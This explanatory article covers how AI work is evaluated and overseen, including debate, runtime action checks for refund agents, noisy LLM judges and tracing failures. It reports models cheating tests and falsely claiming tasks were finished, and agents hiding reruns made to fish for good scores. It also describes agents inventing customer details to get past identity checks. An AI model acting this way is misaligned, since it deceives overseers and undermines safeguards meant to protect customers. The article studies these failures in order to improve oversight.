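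Finally, trial and error can't safely correct the assessment. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the same institute, contrasts this with training an AI to make money, where a developer can try the AI on a pretend trading account, then on a real one, and survive the losses. It is unclear whether alignment research has a similar series of tests that is both safe and informative.

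| Premise | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Safety assessments depend on substitutes and judgement | Strong, since nobody can safely run the direct test |
| People are systematically wrong about these questions | Mostly conjecture, based on the history of other sciences |
| Training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss | Good evidence from preference models and LLM judges, but not from safety research |
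| AI errors are harder to find than human ones | Mostly conjecture |
| Errors are correlated across papers | Likely, but nobody has measured how strongly |
| Trial and error can't safely correct mistakes | Strong for a catastrophic failure, but people dispute how much weaker systems can reveal |

Bowkis and colleagues cite errors by recent models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. These figures don't measure how often people miss such errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many are still fairly easy to catch.

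Ordinary programming provides better evidence that people miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent on tasks that included "silent" defects. They resolved the defect in 10 of 36 such tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. People who often delegated long tasks to AI did no better than others. Participants who rated their own Python skills highly tended to do better, which suggests that a skilled reviewer could have resolved many of these defects. The result is therefore a warning about careless or unskilled review. It doesn't show that expert judgement of safety research is systematically wrong, which is the premise the argument depends on.

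### What people can evaluate

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, shares much of this concern but is more hopeful, because he thinks people can evaluate a large part of alignment research. He sorts research by the methods available for evaluating it:

- In "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether a precise measurement improved. Much of the research that makes AI more capable is like this.
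- In "normal science", such as biology or physics, researchers ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or a hypothesis fits the data. New experiments and mathematics help to correct their answers.
- In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and never get to see the answer before they have to judge the work.

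The categories don't depend on how original the ideas are. Carlsmith counts Einstein's work on relativity as normal science because physicists could check it with mathematics and experiments. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a weak record of evaluating conceptual research. Much alignment research is experimental, and its experiments run at computer speed, so he expects it to be about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. AI could then do much of this research, including experiments on better ways to evaluate conceptual work.

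He also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because this suspect couldn't have invented such a good story. Similarly, evidence about how an AI system behaves in general can support trust in work that people can't fully check. To get such evidence, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark. The results would give them some idea of how it would do on problems too hard for them to mark.

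Carlsmith wants AI to do research as well as the best human experts, which is a more modest goal than reaching the truth directly. Such AI would then do far more research than people could. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that matching human experts is not enough, because they also make undetected errors on these tasks.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it first appears. He accepts that a safety case for an automated researcher is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that combining the evidence won't need major conceptual advances, whereas Bowkis and colleagues expect serious mistakes at this step. His categories help show which parts of the research are at risk, but a good record with individual experiments is little evidence that people can combine the results of hundreds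 of related ones.

### Leike's optimism and the replies

Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is even more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he cites automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into bad behaviour and a third grades the result. Anthropic's models improved considerably by this measure over six months of 2025. He calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

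He also concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though much of its 2025 oversight research focused on them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the team had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If so, the available tests may be unrepresentative, because people can most easily label tasks they already judge well.

Leike doesn't think this has to stop AI from doing alignment research. Experts will be able to read the work of a human-level AI researcher, since it is in their field. If the AI lacks good research taste, developers could train it on examples of taste, or let it try many ideas and keep only the interesting results. It could then replicate those results many times. He adds that decisions based on taste take only a small fraction of his team's research time.

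One reader replied to the post with much the same argument as Bowkis and colleagues, objecting that judgement calls occur throughout research, such as when deciding what to plot or which patterns to mention, so nobody can separate them out and check them all. The reader added that closely related models would tend to make the same subtle mistakes. Leike answered that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can correct errors they notice, and that most small judgement calls don't matter much.

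That answer is reasonable only for errors that people can notice. Replication has the same limit. Repeating an experiment exposes a lucky result, but if the file name revealed to the model that it was being tested, every repeat with that file will have the same fault. Nor is it reassuring that taste takes up little time, because a quick decision about what to measure can determine the value of months of work.

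Leike does not claim that success is assured. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his warning that people still have to do the work. It also quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who similarly thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try.

### Two tests of AI research

Two experiments from 2026 gave agents whole research projects. The agents handled the engineering well, but their conclusions fell short.

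In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate credit for running experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work.

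The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help. Reviewers gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. On the second question, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

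Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But it listed the most serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the tool can distinguish bad research from good or rejects everything, because it reviewed no good papers.

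The human reviewers weren't neutral, since they knew an AI had written the papers and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Still, the scores were at the bottom of the scale, and GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when it attempted the second question with different software. The median forecast from twelve collaborators had been a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better, so the result wasn't very surprising.

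The study shows that these agents lacked research judgement, but not that experts miss their errors, because the experts in the study caught them. Those experts had spent months on the same questions, though, and an ordinary conference reviewer with a few hours might have caught fewer.

The second test had a numerical score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training models, giving each 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch compared the results with a human method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% after allowing for its slower training and counting only the legitimate part of the method. Fable's method didn't improve performance.

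Both agents reported better results than these. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by luck more likely. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points above its average. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out. Both write-ups also made existing ideas look new.

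This was mostly a number-go-up task in Carlsmith's categories. The number could show that a score had risen, but someone had to read what the agents had done to decide whether a new idea had caused the rise. People caught the errors here too, but they had to check every result.

Newer models have improved on the score. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it had probably seen the human paper in training, and it built its method from a partial copy of the paper's method. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that both models and four others fell short of Epoch's standard for its employees on a wider range of work.

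### Breaking a judgement into parts

If people judge a task badly, developers need another way to train a model on it. One option is to break the judgement into parts that people can assess better. This is a form of scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In AI debate, for example, two models argue for opposing answers, and each looks for the weakest step in the other's argument. The judge may then need to settle only that step.

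Some parts of a safety assessment would be easy to check, such as whether an experiment's code ran correctly. Others would still need judgement, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. Bowkis and colleagues think the method is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. The judgements about the parts also have to be combined. This is simple for a deductive argument, which fails if any necessary step is false. A safety assessment combines probabilities whose errors are correlated, and no existing method does this satisfactorily.

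Recent experiments on debate have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges answered questions before and after reading an exchange between AI models.

| Judge and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
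| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The figures for the two AI judges come from one version of the experiment. Reading a debate clearly helped people, but their initial accuracy was ten points lower than that of people with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 judgements, which are small enough that the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. Judgements that are 58% accurate would also be a very noisy training signal.

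Debaters can also exploit a judge's weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) includes debates designed to trigger a known bias. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, and judges who reported more relevant experience were no more accurate. Knowing about the bias didn't help people resist it. A developer therefore couldn't fix the problem by keeping only the verdicts of confident or experienced judges.

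Debate also depends on disagreement, so it can fail when the advisers' errors are correlated. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) models a judge who is less capable than at least one of two advisers, and assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which both agree. Suppose each adviser gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they will agree on a wrong answer for 1% of questions. If they are copies of one model and share every error, they will do so for 10% of questions, and the judge will never see a disagreement.

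Stronger systems are also harder to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier work that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. Another approach grades each step of a model's reasoning. According to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for this approach comes mainly from mathematics and code, while the evidence for debate is mostly theoretical. Steps in mathematics and code often have checkable answers, so these tasks have the least need for step-by-step grading.

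### Training on easier tasks

The other option is to train a model on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. Suppose developers want a model that can design an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since they can score those predictions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers also can't confirm that the skill carried over unless they can judge the new experiments, which is the problem they were trying to avoid.

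Bowkis and colleagues think direct training on human or AI feedback is a better explanation for current models' good writing than skill carrying over from checkable tasks, because people can judge writing fairly well. They therefore disagree with people who cite good writing as evidence of such carryover.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the reward separately to test transfer between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Training on chat prompts with a preference model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with an automatic check. But gains on open-ended tasks levelled off when the reward was an automatic check, regardless of the prompts. Larger gains required a preference model, and they grew as the prompts became more open-ended.

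This is evidence against relying on checkable tasks alone, although the experiments used small models that answered in one turn without extended reasoning. The study also had no human participants, so its gains on open-ended tasks are not evidence that people preferred the answers. If open-ended skill requires a preference model, training brings back the human errors that checkable tasks were supposed to avoid.

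Skills seem to transfer between checkable tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks with hidden tests, then tested it on six other coding benchmarks. The model learned to implement the whole specification and to base its own tests on the requirements instead of on the code it had written. When a task supplied no correct results to compare against, the model constructed some. These habits might well improve research too, but the experiment doesn't test this because all six benchmarks were about coding.

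Neither study used a hard-to-supervise task, and it is difficult to see how one could, since nobody could score the results reliably. Researchers can instead use tasks whose answers are known, but not to the judge. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether those people can spot them with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research that a model hasn't seen, or questions that only specialists can judge. Developers have good reason not to rely on an oversight method that fails these tests, but one that passes could still fail on questions where the specialists themselves are wrong.

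## Testing and monitoring deployed systems

Most systems that companies deploy do work that is more ordinary than safety research, but only some of their requirements are easy to check. Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant that handles refunds. It can talk to customers, look up orders and send money. The shop refunds goods returned within 30 days, sends the money to the original payment method, and lets the assistant make exceptions for faulty goods.

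| Requirement | What can settle it | When the shop finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to this customer | A program that reads the order record | Before the refund |
| The money goes to the original payment method | The same program | Before the refund |
| The customer agreed to this refund | A program if she pressed a button, a judge if she agreed in conversation | Before the refund |
| The exception for faulty goods was reasonable | A person or an LLM judge | After the conversation |
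| The reply explained the decision clearly | A person or an LLM judge | After the conversation |
| The customer's claim was honest | The returned parcel, or a pattern of similar claims | Weeks later, or never |
| The refund resolved the complaint | Whether she contacts the shop again | Weeks later |

The third row shows that a design choice can make a requirement checkable. If users consent by pressing a button, a program can check the record, whereas a reply such as "yeah, go on then" needs interpretation.

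Later outcomes are more likely to reveal wrongly paid claims than wrongly refused ones. The shop may eventually receive an empty parcel after the assistant pays a dishonest claim, but a customer whose honest claim it refuses may shop elsewhere, and nobody will record a mistake.

### Release tests

Before release, the shop can try the assistant on invented cases with a simulated customer. τ²-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, uses this method. *PolicyGuard* (2026) explains that an attempt passes only if the database ends in the right state and the conversation meets a set of requirements written in plain language. For a refund, the database check could confirm that the right amount went to the right card, and the conversation check could confirm that the assistant told the customer how long it would take.

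The cases should include refunds the assistant ought to make as well as ones it ought to refuse, because an assistant that refused every request would never issue a forbidden refund. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents broke none of the rules in 91.2% of 2,640 attempts at tasks with explicit prohibitions. Most of their failures on these tasks came from leaving required work undone.

Trying each case several times gives a better idea of reliability than trying it once. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) ran a GPT-5.4 agent four times on each of 114 retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 80.0% of attempts, but all four times on only 59.6% of tasks. If every attempt had the same independent 80% chance of success, that second figure would be about 41%. The failures must therefore cluster on certain tasks, which developers can examine first.

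Bad work can also pass tests, especially when the tests don't cover the whole policy. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) describes an AI agent that built a retail assistant and tested it on ten cases of its own, including a full refund for a cancelled order. The finished assistant passed all ten but failed about two fifths of a separate set of tests, on parts of the policy that the ten cases did not cover. This is a single run, but human developers can easily make the same mistake.

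### Checks before each action

The shop may never recover a refund sent to the wrong account, so it may not want to rely on tests alone to prevent one. It could also use a runtime check, which is a program that examines each action the assistant proposes and blocks any that breaks a rule.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built such a check for agents in retail, airline and telecom customer service. When an agent proposes an action, the program looks up the relevant facts in the company's database and applies written rules. If a fact is missing, the program blocks the action. The agent can't get past a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed. A confirmation counts only once, and only for the exact action the customer saw.

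The rules are written in Lean, the language of the proof checker, and the researchers proved that the program allows an action only when the rules permit it. The proof doesn't show that the rules, which a language model drafted and people corrected by hand, match the company's policy. It also doesn't cover the step that turns an ordinary conversation into a record of consent.

They tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench. Without the check, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions that changed the database. With it, they carried out none. The cost depended on what the agent heard after a block:

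| Condition | Tasks completed | Blocked actions that later went ahead properly |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.7% | – |
| Check that only says the action did not run | 68.9% | 5.5% |
| Check that also names the broken rule and gives a hint | 70.9% | 9.1% |

Only the fall to 68.9% was statistically significant. The low figures in the last column aren't necessarily a fault, because many of the blocked actions should never go ahead. For example, the assistant shouldn't find a way to refund someone else's order.

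Some blocked actions needed only a small correction. In 252 cases the problem was a detail of the request, such as the account to be credited. When Sankar and colleagues replayed these cases, a program found a permitted alternative for 88 of them, and 64 of those alternatives sent the refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrections, so the study doesn't show how many more tasks they would have completed with them.

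A check on an agent's actions also can't prevent harm caused by what the agent says. The agent could tell a customer that her money is on its way without sending any. In a separate test in which attackers tried to misdirect the agent, attacks that worked through the reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel conversations with the check, compared with 41.0% without it.

### Blocking an action does not complete the task

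The shop also makes a mistake if the check blocks a refund that the customer is entitled to. Kang and colleagues measured both whether the agent refused forbidden changes and whether it made permitted ones, using 50 airline tasks split about evenly between the two.

| Safeguard | Success when the agent should refuse | Success when it should make the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
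| Fixed code that checks each action | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| A language model that checks each action | 100% | 44.2% |
| A language model that guides the whole procedure | 97.9% | 58.7% |

The fixed code made the agent better at refusing but halved its success at permitted changes. Checking single actions doesn't always have this effect, since the language-model check left success at permitted changes about the same. The researchers' own method, which turns the policy into a map of the procedure, had the best overall result. A second model tracks the conversation on this map and gives the agent the next step, such as identifying the customer before discussing a booking.

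A refund assistant might gain little from such guidance. In retail, success rose from 80.0% to 80.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In telecom, it rose from 38.4% to 86.6%. Kang and colleagues found that 54.0% of the telecom policy's requirements depend on the order of steps, compared with 3.6% in retail. The guidance also costs about $0.40 per conversation. An agent can get past a warning by immediately repeating the action.

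Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report a more pessimistic result in *The Verifier Tax*. They had a language model check each action an agent proposed and send unacceptable ones back for revision. The check intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. The table compares agents without a check to agents whose checker knew the safety rules.

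| Model and tasks | Completed, no check | Completed safely, no check | Completed, with check | Completed safely, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The agents almost never completed a task safely even without a check, so the check didn't cause the low rates. It mostly failed to improve them and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The main violation was inventing a customer's details to get past identification. When one customer was reluctant to share her details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

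The 94% interception rate is hard to reconcile with an audit that found violations in nearly every retail task GPT-OSS-20B completed. The checker may have missed the invented details. A program could catch these by requiring every customer number to come from an earlier database result. Both models were also small and failed most tasks under every condition.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and gave this finding its lowest certainty rating because nobody had replicated it. The review attributes the result to agents looking for another unsafe route after being blocked. That may happen, but the agents in this study were already inventing details when nothing blocked them.

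*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a better outcome. On the airline and retail tasks where its check blocked at least one action, agents completed about as many tasks as without the check and followed the rules more closely. Average running time changed by less than 7% and cost by less than 4%. An agent can therefore still finish a task after a check blocks an action, provided it can find a permitted way to do so.

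### What a noisy grader costs

Once the assistant is live, the shop also wants to know whether its explanations are getting worse. Suppose an LLM judge reads conversations and accepts or rejects each explanation. Let p be the true share of good explanations. The judge accepts some of the good ones (the true accept rate) and, by mistake, some of the bad ones (the false accept rate). The pass rate that the shop observes is

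observed pass rate = p × (true accept rate) + (1 − p) × (false accept rate)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good explanations and 20% of bad ones, and an update to the assistant reduces the share of good explanations from 80% to 75%.

| | True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 76% |
| After the update | 75% | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 72.5% |

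The judge's score slightly understates the assistant's performance and shows a 5-point fall as 3.5 points. In general, the measured change equals the true change multiplied by the difference between the judge's two accept rates, which is 0.7 here. If the two rates were equal, the score would stay the same even if the assistant's performance changed.

A smaller change takes more data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the number of outputs needed from each version is about

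n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²

where q₁ and q₂ are the observed pass rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. A perfect check would observe 0.80 and 0.75, so n is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090. The noisy judge observes 0.76 and 0.725, so n is 7.84 × 0.3818 / 0.001225, or about 2,440. A shop that handles 300 refund requests a day would have to wait about eight days instead of four.

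The judge could still detect the fall for less money than careful staff who made no mistakes, if the staff cost more than 2.2 times as much per conversation. A worse judge quickly loses this advantage. A judge with accept rates of 80% and 40% would need about 8,070 outputs from each version.

A team that knows the judge's two accept rates can rearrange the equation to estimate the true pass rate:

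p = (observed pass rate − false accept rate) / (true accept rate − false accept rate)

In the example, (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.7 gives 80%. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to LLM judges and estimate the accept rates from a human-labelled sample.

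The correction removes the bias but doesn't make the change any easier to detect, and a small labelled sample adds uncertainty. Suppose staff label 200 conversations, 160 of them good and 40 bad. Errors in the two accept rates would leave the corrected pass rate uncertain by about 6 points either way, no matter how many conversations the judge then graded. The correction is also unstable if the judge barely distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If the judge accepts 60% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones, a one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimate.

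An error in estimating the judge's accept rates for good and bad outputs matters less when comparing versions. If those rates are the same for both versions and the judge accepts good outputs more often than bad ones, the error changes the apparent size of a fall in quality but can't make it look like a rise.

### When the grader changes

The judge's accept rates may change. Suppose the assistant's true rate falls from 80% to 75% while the judge's false accept rate rises from 20% to 34%. The observed rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.34 = 76%, the same as before, so the shop doesn't see the decline. If the assistant instead stays at 80% but the judge's true accept rate falls from 90% to about 85.6%, the observed rate falls to 72.5%, and the assistant appears to have declined when it hasn't. Grading more conversations with the judge wouldn't reveal either mistake.

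A judge's errors can change when its provider updates the model or somebody edits its instructions. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that even an unchanged judge can agree with people less often when the incoming cases change. For example, the refund judge may do well on late parcels but badly on photographs of damaged goods, which become common after Christmas.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether the product got worse or the judge changed. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of outputs, called anchors. The current judge then regrades anchors at regular intervals. Since the anchors and their human labels never change, a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge.

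The team also has to avoid false alarms from testing too often. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has that risk each time someone runs it, so repeated tests will eventually signal a change that isn't there. When Li repeated a standard test after every new observation, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

Li's method works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The running total starts at 1 and rises or falls a little with each anchor. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often someone checks it. A total that reaches 20 is therefore good evidence that the judge has changed.

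Li tested this on two real changes to a judge. The first replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. The second gave the judge stricter instructions, which lowered the scores it gave and could easily have made the product look worse. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset.

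The method is designed to attribute both alarms to the judge if the product's score and the anchors raise them at about the same time, so a real decline that coincides with a judge update could go unnoticed. The anchors are also fixed, so they can't detect the problem with the Christmas photographs, and people need to label new cases to find it.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes how a team monitors an LLM judge after deployment. Every week, people relabel about 300 outputs, with extra weight on newer products, where the judge is most likely to be wrong. If the judge's agreement with the majority label falls more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's, the team revises the judge's rubric. A person reviews the new rubric before it goes live, and the team keeps the old one in case it needs to revert. Comparing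 the judge with people is more sensible than expecting perfection. But the standard deviation measures how much the raters differ, so the threshold is most lenient on the criteria people disagree about most.

### What companies rely on

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 306 people who build AI agents and interviews with 20 teams between April and November 2025. It concentrates on the 86 survey responses about systems already in use or on trial. Of the respondents, 74% said they evaluated these systems with human review, 52% with LLM judges and 42% with rules that a program can apply. Respondents could choose several methods.

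These percentages come from only 31 respondents, of whom about 23 used human review, 16 used judges and 13 used rules. The lead for human review is fairly clear, but a difference of three people is weak evidence that judges are more common than rules. The survey is also more than a year old, and the researchers recruited respondents largely through their own events and networks.

In the interviews, every team that used an LLM judge also used human review. Some sent the judge's low-confidence cases to experts and had people check a random sample of the rest. The refund shop could do the same, and the random sample would help it notice cases where the judge was confident but wrong.

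Some of the evidence suggests that companies choose tasks they can check rather than accept tasks they can't. Of the respondents with deployed agents, 80% wanted higher productivity and only 12% wanted to reduce risk. Teams can measure productivity by timing the work, whereas a reduction in risk may take years to show. Pan and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of verification may partly explain this pattern.

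However, an output can be hard to check even when its benefit is easy to measure. The shop can time a refund without knowing whether the decision was right. Many of the systems in the study work in customer support, human resources or compliance, where rules capture only part of what matters. Coding agents were a rare exception, because their developers could run tests. One team's insurance agent got its feedback from financial losses and delays in approving patients' treatment. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers.

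Teams seem to accept such tasks but limit what the agent can do. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some agents could read a company's systems but not change them, and others proposed actions for an expert to approve. A shop might similarly let its assistant pay small refunds but refer large ones to staff. These limits reduce the harm from a mistake, though the decisions remain just as hard to check.

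The study can't settle how much checkability influences the choice of task, because it covers only systems that reached users or at least a trial. Companies may have abandoned many projects that they couldn't evaluate, and the study would not include those.

### From results to decisions

A team can collect good evidence and still struggle to act on it. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products with language models, in fields from healthcare to education. Seventeen had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

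Test results don't always show a team what to change. A tester told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising, which was useful to know, but the cause could have been the tone of the instructions, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. A precise score can be just as unhelpful, because the prompt, the model and the documents it retrieves all affect the result. One practitioner asked, "Which dials do I change?" Finding the faulty step therefore takes separate investigation.

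The other reason was that nobody had agreed what to do in response to a result. One interviewee asked colleagues, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" (Groundedness is how well an answer is supported by its source documents.) The best answer she got was that the team would watch for trends. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, no one replied. A better metric wouldn't fix this. Before release, the refund shop could decide to suspend automatic refunds after a single payment to the wrong account, and to have two staff members read 100 rejected conversations if the judge's score falls significantly.

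Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found an extreme case in an agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, the automatic gate that decided whether the agent was fit for release flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the product's LLM judge noted suspected bugs in 125. These notes didn't affect the gate, because it wasn't connected to the judge and reacted only when the agent crashed, failed to respond or broke a fixed rule.

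The judge's rubric also made the notes harder to use, because it had categories for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, but none for mistakes with orders. Of 114 notes about confirming an order or the contents of the basket, the judge filed 113 under tone of voice. These numbers are approximate because a keyword search sorted the notes by subject. Someone who looked only at the category totals would have tried to fix the agent's tone instead of its mistakes with orders.

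No statistical correction could have recovered the true pass rate from the gate's score. A gate that accepts everything has the same accept rate for good and bad conversations, and the correction formula divides by the difference between those two rates, which is zero. The judge was also better at detecting faults within one reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than faults that depend on several messages. For example, if a customer asks for a refund, changes her mind and gets the refund anyway, the final message may still be polite.

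van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning the evaluation along with the product, keeping a shared record of what the team learns, and changing one thing at a time. These suggestions come from teams that seemed to cope better and from earlier research, and the study didn't test them. It also relies on what people said about their own work in early 2025.

Changing one thing at a time helps identify causes, but with a noisy grader it can require many graded conversations. To test four separate changes against the current assistant and detect a five-point fall from each, the shop would need about 2,440 graded conversations for each of five versions, or 12,200 in all. It can usually use fewer if it gives every version the same requests, because differences in difficulty between requests then largely cancel out.

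## Tracing a failure to its cause

A team can tell from a falling pass rate that its agent has got worse, but it still has to find which step to fix. Failure attribution means identifying the step or component that caused a system to fail. It is difficult because an early mistake may look harmless until its effects appear many steps later, and the effects are often easier to see than the mistake.

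### The decisive error

Most research on attribution looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write this as a formula. Let Z be a test that gives a run 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Take a failed run, keep everything before step t, replace the agent's action at step t with a better one, and let the agent continue. The decisive error is the earliest step for which the new run succeeds:

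t* = min { t : Z(run corrected at t) = 1 }

The definition needs Z twice, to establish that the original run failed and that the corrected run succeeded, so a decisive error is undefined without a test of success. The step must also have been a mistake. Otherwise, the first step would count as the decisive error in every failure, even if it was sensible, because replacing it with one that gives away the answer would make the run succeed.

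*DataTrace* (2026) measures how well agents trace faults in data to their source, including faults that don't make any test fail. When values had drifted silently, models in the GPT-5 family still found about 96% of the relevant evidence but often couldn't confirm a single cause. GPT-5 did only slightly worse on these faults than on ones that made a test fail (0.78 against 0.83), while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini never identified the cause of a silent drift.

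### A wrong number

Suppose a retailer asks an agent how many of its 20 shops sold more in 2025 than in 2024. The right answer is 12, but the agent says 11. Its log has five steps:

1. It plans to compare the two years.
2. It opens a table of sales for 2023, 2024 and 2025.
3. It copies the figures, but for one shop it takes the 2023 figure instead of the 2024 one.
4. It counts 11 shops with higher sales.
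5. It reports 11.

To find the cause, a developer restores the run to the point just before step 3, puts in the right figure and lets the agent continue. The agent now reports 12. Correcting step 4 or step 5 would also produce 12, but step 3 is the cause because the first mistake occurs there.

A single replay could succeed by luck, because an agent's choices are partly random. The developer can therefore restart the original run several times from each point, without correcting anything. The results might look like this:

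| Restart after | Successes in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh start) | 8 |
| Step 1 | 8 |
| Step 2 | 8 |
| Step 3 | 1 |
| Step 4 | 0 |
| Step 5 | 0 |

The chance of success falls from 80% to 10% at step 3, so this method also identifies step 3 as the cause. But the two methods can give different results. If the table were so confusing that the agent nearly always copied the wrong figure, its chance of success would be close to zero from the start. The chance would then barely fall at step 3, although correcting that step would still repair the run.

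### A weak report

Suppose the agent writes a report on the market for electric bikes, and three readers call it weak. Ana blames the sources, because the agent used press articles instead of company accounts. Ben blames the framing, because the report estimates the size of the market when he wanted to know whether to enter it. Carla blames the prose. The developer can replay the run with each correction, but whether a correction fixes the report depends on who reads it.

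| Correction | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better sources | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
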